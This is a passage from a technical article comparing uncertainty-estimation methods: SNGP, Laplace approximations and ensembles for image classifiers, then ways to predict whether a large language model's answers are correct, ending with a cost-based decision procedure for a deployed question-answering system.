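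Part of this gain comes from the training loss, however. The separate curves allow a loss that treats each class as its own yes-or-no question, and that loss already improved the networks without a Gaussian layer. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is also limited, because the tests used slightly corrupted ImageNet images. The best AUROC for telling them from clean ones was 0.64.

### How SNGP compares with plain networks and ensembles

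In Liu and colleagues' own tests, SNGP came close to a deep ensemble at a fraction of the cost. Here are their results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Log loss, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.2% | 0.032 | 0.939 | 3.21 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.857 | 2.82 |

SNGP had the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble had clearly lower log loss, which also depends on accuracy. On the chatbot task, SNGP was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting requests outside the chatbot's services, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.964. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that SNGP matches an ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

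Results are much less favourable in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which compares a plain ResNet50 with 23 uncertainty methods on ImageNet, with three runs of each. In selective prediction, the model declines to answer for the images with the highest total uncertainty, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all refusal rates. The other two columns give the AUROC for using epistemic uncertainty to distinguish unfamiliar images from ImageNet ones. The "near" images show objects that resemble ImageNet classes, and the "far" ones show textures, plants and animals.

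| Method | Selective prediction | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

The variational last layer fits a Gaussian over the final weights during training instead of afterwards. Among the 24 entries, SNGP ranks 21st on selective prediction, 15th on near images and 16th on far ones, below the plain network on all three. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network trained from scratch, SNGP scores 0.847 on near images, compared with 0.872 for the plain network and 0.901 for the ensemble.

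Laplace detects far images as well as the ensemble does. Training the ensemble's ten networks took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours for a single model. But the ensemble's result also depends on how its uncertainty is calculated. It reaches 0.828 on far images when the uncertainty is based on the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the networks give each class.

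The two sets of results for SNGP differ for several reasons. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from a network already trained without spectral normalisation and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs, so some collapse may already have been present. Liu and colleagues' procedure applies spectral normalisation throughout training. The two groups also measured uncertainty differently. Liu and colleagues ranked images by the highest class probability, and Hofman and colleagues by the disagreement among 100 samples from the Gaussian process layer.

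Those samples seldom differ in their most likely class. When Hofman and colleagues switched to a measure that counts only such differences, SNGP's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.847 to 0.563, close to random guessing. The ensemble's AUROC fell only from 0.901 to 0.799.

Unsuitable settings probably explain some of the gap. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from its original paper, but Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the spectral limit to each network. In another test, each model repeatedly chose 1,000 more handwritten letters for people to label. The plain network averaged 93% accuracy with random choices, while SNGP averaged 29%. A poor choice of letters can't explain accuracy that low, so the classifier itself must have trained badly.

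The benchmark shows that SNGP with standard settings can be worse than a plain network, but not that a well-tuned SNGP is, so a user needs to compare the two on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg mention a 2022 study by Janis Postels and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about single-network methods in general, finding that their reliability varied with architecture and training choices. A last-layer Laplace approximation is easier to try first, because it requires no retraining and the user can remove it if it doesn't help.

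### Uncertainty about the features

All the last-layer methods treat the features h(x) as known. But the network learned them from the same limited data, and another training run would have produced different ones.

A last-layer method can miss much of the output variance, even in a network with two weights. Let f(x) = a × max(0, bx), where b determines the feature and a is the last layer, with trained values a = 2 and b = 1. Suppose the weights have independent posteriors, each with variance 0.01. At x = 3 the output is 6. The derivative with respect to a is 3, so a last-layer method gives a variance of 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Linearised Laplace over both weights also includes the derivative with respect to b, which is 6. This adds 0.01 × 6² = 0.36 to the variance and raises the standard deviation to 0.67, more than twice the last-layer value.

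Hofman and colleagues' benchmark includes ten classifiers that share one network's features and differ only in their last layer. Using their disagreement to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. With fixed features, the log loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so all ten classifiers converge to nearly the same solution. A deep ensemble of ten separately trained networks reached 0.90 on unfamiliar images close to the training data and 0.93 on images far from it.

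Linearised Laplace includes some uncertainty about the features, but only for networks close to the trained one. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP and similar methods miss the differences between separately trained networks, which are the main source of disagreement within an ensemble.

Liu and colleagues recommend training several SNGPs and averaging them. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this ensemble had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.092 for an ordinary deep ensemble and 0.099 for a single SNGP. On ImageNet, its log loss was only slightly lower than the ordinary ensemble's (0.851 against 0.857). Its calibration error there was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP, so it would need recalibrating on held-out data.

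## Choosing an uncertainty method for a large language model

Several of the earlier methods need too much memory for large language models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights on 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words). An exact Gaussian process over those tokens would need a kernel matrix with 10²⁶ entries, or 800 million exabytes in double precision. A Laplace approximation with a full covariance over the weights would need 4.9×10¹⁹ entries, or 196 exabytes in single precision. A deep ensemble of five models avoids the memory problem but requires five pretraining runs.

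A last-layer Gaussian process or Laplace approximation still fits in memory for a large language model. With 4,096 features, one shared covariance matrix takes 67 MB. But these methods estimate uncertainty about the next token, while a user wants to know whether the whole answer is right. The next token can be uncertain just because there are many ways to word the same fact. It can also be almost certain in the middle of a false statement. For example, after "The capital of Australia is Syd", the next token is very likely "ney".

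### Predicting whether an answer is correct

One can leave the language model as it is and train a separate classifier to predict whether an answer is right. The classifier trains on answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, so n is small. With 2,000 marked answers, the kernel matrix takes 32 MB, and factorising it takes 2.7×10⁹ operations, less than a millisecond on the graphics processor assumed earlier. Marking the answers takes much longer, 67 hours at two minutes each.

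The options differ in the access they need, in the number of marked answers, and in the computation they add.

| Method | Access to the model | Marked answers | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | About 100, to calibrate | None, or about 10 more answers |
| Sampled answers compared by meaning | Text only | About 100, to calibrate | 10 to 20 more answers |
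| Stated confidence | Text only | About 100, to calibrate | One short question |
| Probe on activations | Weights | Hundreds to thousands | Almost none |
| Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning | Weights | The fine-tuning data | Usually several passes |
| Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty | Text only | 200 or more | 10 to 20 more answers |
| Pinocchio | Text only | About 100, to calibrate | One pass through a small model |

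### Token probabilities

Some interfaces return the probability of each token in an answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. This takes no extra computation, but the result depends on the wording. If the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "The city is Paris", both answers look doubtful even though the model always names the same city.

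Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) estimates it from ten sampled answers, keeping only those above a probability cutoff. Suppose three answers remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their −p log p terms add up to 0.90. If these are the three most likely answers, every other answer has a probability of at most 0.1, so the remaining probability of 0.2 adds at least 0.2 × −log 0.1 = 0.46. The entropy is therefore at least 1.36, and the method uses this lower bound as its uncertainty score.

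For the open model Gemma-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.841. The probability of the single most likely answer did nearly as well, at 0.812. The cutoff was tuned for each model and dataset on about 100 validation questions, so even this method, which needs no training, uses some labels.

Token probabilities can fail on harder questions. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave 700 difficult questions to Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 21% correctly. The average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413 for predicting which answers were correct, worse than guessing.

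### Sampled answers compared by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer, regardless of its wording. The user samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the entropy is 0.80. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when all agree to 2.30 when all differ.

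The grouping usually relies on a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other, and that model makes mistakes. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) reprint an example in which the second model judged two answers different, although both say that mitochondria supply cells with energy. A sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, gave the two answers a similarity of 0.974 out of 1.

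Kernel language entropy, by Alexander Nikitin and colleagues (2024), measures degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups. It builds a kernel matrix over the n sampled answers, divides it by n and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56. Two identical answers give 0, and two unrelated answers give 0.69.

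*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) splits this entropy into two parts. The method generates several clarified versions of a question and samples answers to each. The average entropy within a version counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the rest counts as aleatoric, since it comes from the ambiguity of the question. The paper's example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could refer to a team or a player. If the model always names the same team for one version and the same player for the other, the epistemic part is zero, even if the player is the wrong one.

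Sampling more answers barely improved semantic entropy on the 700 difficult questions, where its AUROC was 0.476 with ten samples and 0.477 with forty. The same program reached 0.740 on TriviaQA. Hayes and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. On long reasoning problems, the language model often repeats the same wrong reasoning in every sample, and the model that compares meanings performs poorly on answers of several paragraphs because it was designed for pairs of short sentences. Sampling therefore suits short factual answers.

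### Stated confidence

For a closed model, the method that needs the least computation is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always gave values close to certainty. On 1,500 short factual questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.825 for the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with the given one.

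The stated confidences were not valid probabilities either. Only one answer to a factual question can be right, so the confidences in the different answers should add up to 1. Their sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model gave each answer a confidence close to 1.

A model's stated confidence is a weak signal and should be one input among several. It is still worth collecting, because it takes one short question and Platt scaling can correct its overall level.

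### Probes on activations

If the weights are open, the user can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute while it processes an answer. SAPLMA, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), trains a small neural network to predict from one layer's activations whether a statement is true. Semantic entropy probes, by Jannik Kossen and colleagues (2024), predict whether sampled answers would have high semantic entropy, so the user doesn't have to sample at prediction time.

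Like a last-layer Laplace approximation, a linear probe with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a Gaussian process classifier with the kernel h(x)·h(x′), where h(x) is now the list of activations. With 2,000 marked answers, it needs no sparse approximation. As with SNGP, feature collapse can make its variance too small. A probe works only for the network it was trained on, so when the model changes, the user has to collect new activations and train again.

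### Bayesian versions of low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. With 64 such pairs, a full covariance over all their entries would still take 70 TB, so Bayesian versions of LoRA use simpler covariance structures.

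Laplace-LoRA, by Adam Yang and colleagues (2023), fine-tunes as usual and then fits a layer-by-layer Laplace approximation to the entries of the LoRA matrices A and B. BLoB, by Yibin Wang and colleagues (2024), uses variational inference to learn a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning. Training-free Bayesianization, by Haizhou Shi and colleagues (2024), adds random noise to the weights of a finished LoRA model and searches for the largest noise level that hardly reduces performance on a small dataset. BLoB and the training-free method average predictions over several random draws of the weights.

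These methods suit tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as sorting fault reports into ten categories, where the spread in class probabilities across draws has a clear meaning. Their variance reflects only the uncertainty that the fine-tuning data left unresolved. Every draw uses the same pretrained weights, so a false fact learned in pretraining will usually appear in every draw.

### Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty

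Hoche and colleagues combine sampled answers with a Gaussian process classifier. Their method, Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty, needs only the text of the answers.

1. Sample 20 answers to the question.
2. Turn each answer into a vector of length 1 with a sentence encoder.
3. Compute the 20-by-20 matrix of dot products between the vectors, called the Gram matrix, and sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest.
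4. Feed the 20 eigenvalues to a Gaussian process classifier with a Matérn kernel, which returns the probability that the answers are right.

The eigenvalues describe how the answers divide by meaning. With an ideal encoder, two answers have a dot product of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The Gram matrix then consists of blocks of ones, and a block for c answers has one eigenvalue equal to c. If 14 answers have one meaning and 6 have another, the eigenvalues are 14, 6 and eighteen zeros.

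Real encoders only approximate this. In a test with 10 paraphrases of one answer and 5 of another, the two largest eigenvalues averaged 8.41 and 3.96 instead of 10 and 5. The language model's own activations were less accurate, giving 11.73 and 1.85, which nearly merges the two meanings. Unlike a fixed entropy formula, the classifier can learn to allow for such errors.

To get training labels, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters compared each of the 20 answers with a reference answer, and the majority verdict became the label. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled the test data. The tests covered six models and eight datasets of questions about images, image classification and text questions. These are averages over models and datasets:

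| Method | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy from token probabilities | 0.751 | 0.133 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.755 | 0.200 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.765 | 0.206 |
| Probe on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.761 | 0.200 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.711 | 0.252 |
| Semantic Gaussian Process, trained on pooled data | 0.766 | 0.155 |
| Semantic Gaussian Process | 0.788 | 0.115 |

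The version trained on data pooled from several models and datasets ranks answers no better than kernel language entropy, so the gain in AUROC comes from labels for the particular model and dataset. Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the Gaussian process had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.86 on the four vision models, against 0.65 to 0.70 for semantic entropy probes. On a set of radiology questions, the probes had a higher AUROC on all four models, with 0.79 to 0.82 against 0.70 to 0.77.

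The classifier needs few labels. These results are for VizWiz with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training questions | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.858 | 0.037 |
| 2,000 | 0.856 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.851 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.848 | 0.066 |

Kernel language entropy, which trains no classifier, reached 0.834 here. Performance barely changes between 200 and 10,000 examples, which suggests a simple relationship, roughly that more agreement means a better chance of being right. A simpler classifier might learn it just as well. None of the nine rival methods feeds the same eigenvalues to a logistic regression or a support vector machine, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Gaussian process itself contributes. The choice of kernel hardly mattered either, with AUROCs between 0.748 and 0.750 for four kernels. A logistic regression on the same eigenvalues is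 worth trying first.

A classifier trained on one model's answers also works on another's, because the eigenvalues don't depend on the model's internals. On general-knowledge questions about images, the classifier for the LLaVA model had an AUROC of 0.821 when trained on LLaVA's own answers, and between 0.784 and 0.816 when trained on another model's. Calibration transferred less reliably. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the calibration error was 0.182 when the classifier was trained on Qwen's own answers, and between 0.115 and 0.274 when it was trained on another model's. A user who moves to a new model can therefore keep the classifier but should recalibrate it.

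### Pinocchio, a neural rival

Pinocchio is a small language model fine-tuned to judge other models' answers, published by Hayes and colleagues in September 2026. Its input is the question, the answer and, if available, the name of the model that wrote the answer. It outputs one token, "i" for incorrect or "ii" for correct, and the softmax of the two logits gives the probability that the answer is correct. The method requires no sampling and no access to the other model's internals.

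The training data were 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, on 20 benchmarks. Strong models rarely fail easy tests, so the researchers mostly picked benchmarks on which these models score between 20% and 80%. They put all answers to the same question in the same data split so that no test question appeared in training. Training the classifier took two to three hours on four GPUs. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the one with 8 billion.

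On held-out answers from the seven models, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.862. The next table compares it on 1,953 test answers with methods that need less computation. The table's figures are rounded slightly differently.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
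| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

About 52% of the test answers were right, so forecasting 52% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.25. Recalibrated stated confidence barely improves on that, but Pinocchio does much better.

Pinocchio also transferred to thirteen models not used in its training, with a mean AUROC of 0.814. For GPT-6 Astra, released after its training, the AUROC was 0.804. However, its probabilities needed correction. On four open models the average calibration error was 0.259, and Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers reduced it to 0.076.

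### How evaluations mislead

Isotonic regression on stated confidence has the lowest calibration error in that table, 0.009, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues criticise the field for relying on calibration because even a constant forecast can be well calibrated, such as a 30% chance of rain announced every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. They add that a score calibrated over a whole benchmark can still be far off on part of it.

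AUROC has a related problem, which affects Pinocchio's headline figure. The share of right answers in its test set ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another. Suppose a forecaster knew only which benchmark an answer came from and gave every answer that benchmark's accuracy. Based on the published counts, its AUROC would be about 0.75 and its calibration error zero, which would beat every low-compute method in the table. The 0.75 is slightly too high because the accuracies come from the test set itself.

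Pinocchio's input includes the names of the benchmark and the model, and without them its AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813. Within single benchmarks, its AUROC averages 0.793. A stricter test used 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong. Among answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.726, so Pinocchio does extract information from the answer itself. A company whose users all ask similar questions should expect an AUROC closer to 0.73 or 0.79 than to 0.86. The 0.788 for Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty is already an average over separate datasets, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than their headline figures suggest, although they were tested on different models and questions.

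Correctness labels can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, so they can mark a correct paraphrase wrong. Hoche and colleagues give each set of 20 answers one label, decided by majority. If 12 of the 20 are right, the label is "correct", but a user who sees one of the 20 at random gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

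Matta and colleagues also test whether the confidences are logically consistent. They use two-step questions, such as asking for the birthplace of a film's director. Telling the model who the director is leaves only the second step, so its confidence should not fall. Confidence measured as the share of agreeing samples fell on 31% of the questions. Some of these drops are due to chance, because a share estimated from 16 samples has a standard deviation of up to 12.5 percentage points. Stated confidence fell on only 4.9% of the questions, but a low rate is expected because stated confidence is nearly always close to 100%.

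### Errors the model makes every time

A Gaussian process classifier gives a variance along with its probability. This variance describes how well the marked answers determine the link between the eigenvalues and correctness, and Hoche and colleagues warn against reading it as the language model's uncertainty.

Suppose that all 20 answers agreed for 400 of 2,000 marked questions, and that the model was right on 360 of these. With an ideal encoder, all 400 questions have the same eigenvalues, one equal to 20 and nineteen equal to zero. Any new question with 20 matching answers has these eigenvalues too, so the classifier gives it a probability of about 90% of being answered correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong. The standard error of that 90% is 1.5 percentage points with 400 such examples and 0.5 with 4,000. More labels reduce the variance, but about one in ten of these answers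 is still wrong, and the eigenvalues don't show which.

To this classifier the remaining errors are noise, although someone with a reference book could remove them, as with the Swahili word "kichwa".

The classifier can catch errors when the answers don't all agree. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CIFAR-10, the same answer appeared at least ten times for 4,058 images. About 500 of these answers were wrong, judging by the published rates. The classifier gave a low probability to 304 of the wrong answers, but also to about 550 correct ones.

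The researchers also use the variance to reject predictions that are close to 50% relative to their standard deviation. On one dataset, this raised the AUROC of the remaining predictions from 0.848 to 0.879. Rejecting the predictions closest to 50%, without using the variance, would probably also raise the AUROC for any classifier, so a fair test would compare the two rules at the same number of rejections.

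The variance can also miss a change of topic. If new users ask about tax law and the model repeats one wrong answer 20 times, the eigenvalues look like those of the most reliable training examples, and the variance is small. A Gaussian process on an embedding of the question can respond to the new topic, because the embedding contains information about the topic. Catching a repeated error in a familiar topic requires outside information, such as a source document, a different model's answer or a classifier like Pinocchio trained on marked answers. Pinocchio also misses some of these errors. In its test set, it gave 48 wrong answers a probability of being correct above 90%, and many of them were fluent but false descriptions of images.

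### A decision procedure

The choice can follow these steps.

1. Work out the probability above which it pays to use an answer without checking it.
2. Mark a random sample of real answers, and keep the most recent ones for testing.
3. Start with the baselines: the share of right answers for each type of question, and either token probabilities or stated confidence after Platt scaling.
4. Add the method that the access allows. With open weights, train a probe. For a fine-tuned model with fixed answer options, try Laplace-LoRA. With text only, use Pinocchio, and add sampled answers if the answers are short and the extra computation is affordable.
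5. Feed the scores into a logistic regression, then into a Gaussian process, and keep the Gaussian process only if it has a lower log loss on the test answers.
6. Keep marking random answers after the launch.

For example, a company might run several wind farms whose technicians ask a closed model about turbine repairs and get only text back. Engineers have checked 1,000 answers and found 850 right, and new sites with different turbines join every few months. A wrong answer that reaches a technician costs five times as much as an engineer's check. If a check costs 1, using an answer unchecked costs 5(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The company should therefore use an answer unchecked if p is above 0.8.

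Since 85% of the answers are right and each error costs 5, using every answer unchecked costs an average of 0.75 per answer. Checking every answer costs 1 per answer, so a classifier has to bring the average below 0.75 to be useful. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 700, of which 665 are right, and sends the other 300 to an engineer. The 35 errors cost 175 and the checks cost 300, for an average of 0.475 per answer.

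The company fits the classifier on the oldest 600 answers, fits the Platt curve on the next 200 and tests on the latest 200. Questions about the same fault should stay in the same part. The inputs are Pinocchio's score, the stated confidence and the eigenvalues from ten sampled answers. In one test by Hoche and colleagues, ten samples were nearly as good as twenty, with AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.841. For 600 answers the kernel matrix takes 3 MB, so the Gaussian process is easy to try. But the 200 test answers will include only about 30 wrong ones, too few to detect a small difference between classifiers. Unless the Gaussian process is clearly better, the logistic regression is the sensible choice.

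The Gaussian process is more useful for detecting new kinds of question. A one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian process on question embeddings can flag questions unlike the 1,000 marked ones, and the company sends the flagged questions to an engineer regardless of the classifier's probability. A conformal correction would not replace this step, because its guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones.

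Engineers also mark 50 answers a week, chosen at random from all answers, because marking only the doubtful ones would miss errors in answers that the classifier rated highly. If accuracy falls from 85% to 70% as new sites join, the drop is about three standard errors in a single week's sample.

If right and wrong answers still get the same scores and only their proportions have changed, the classifier's odds all need multiplying by 0.41, because the odds of being right have fallen from 850:150 to 70:30. An answer with a probability of 90% has odds of 9, which become 3.7, or 79%. That is below the threshold, so the answer now goes to an engineer. After two more weeks the company has 150 recent answers, enough to refit the Platt curve. If the AUROC on those answers has also fallen, recalibration can't fix it, and the company has to retrain the classifier with answers from the new sites.
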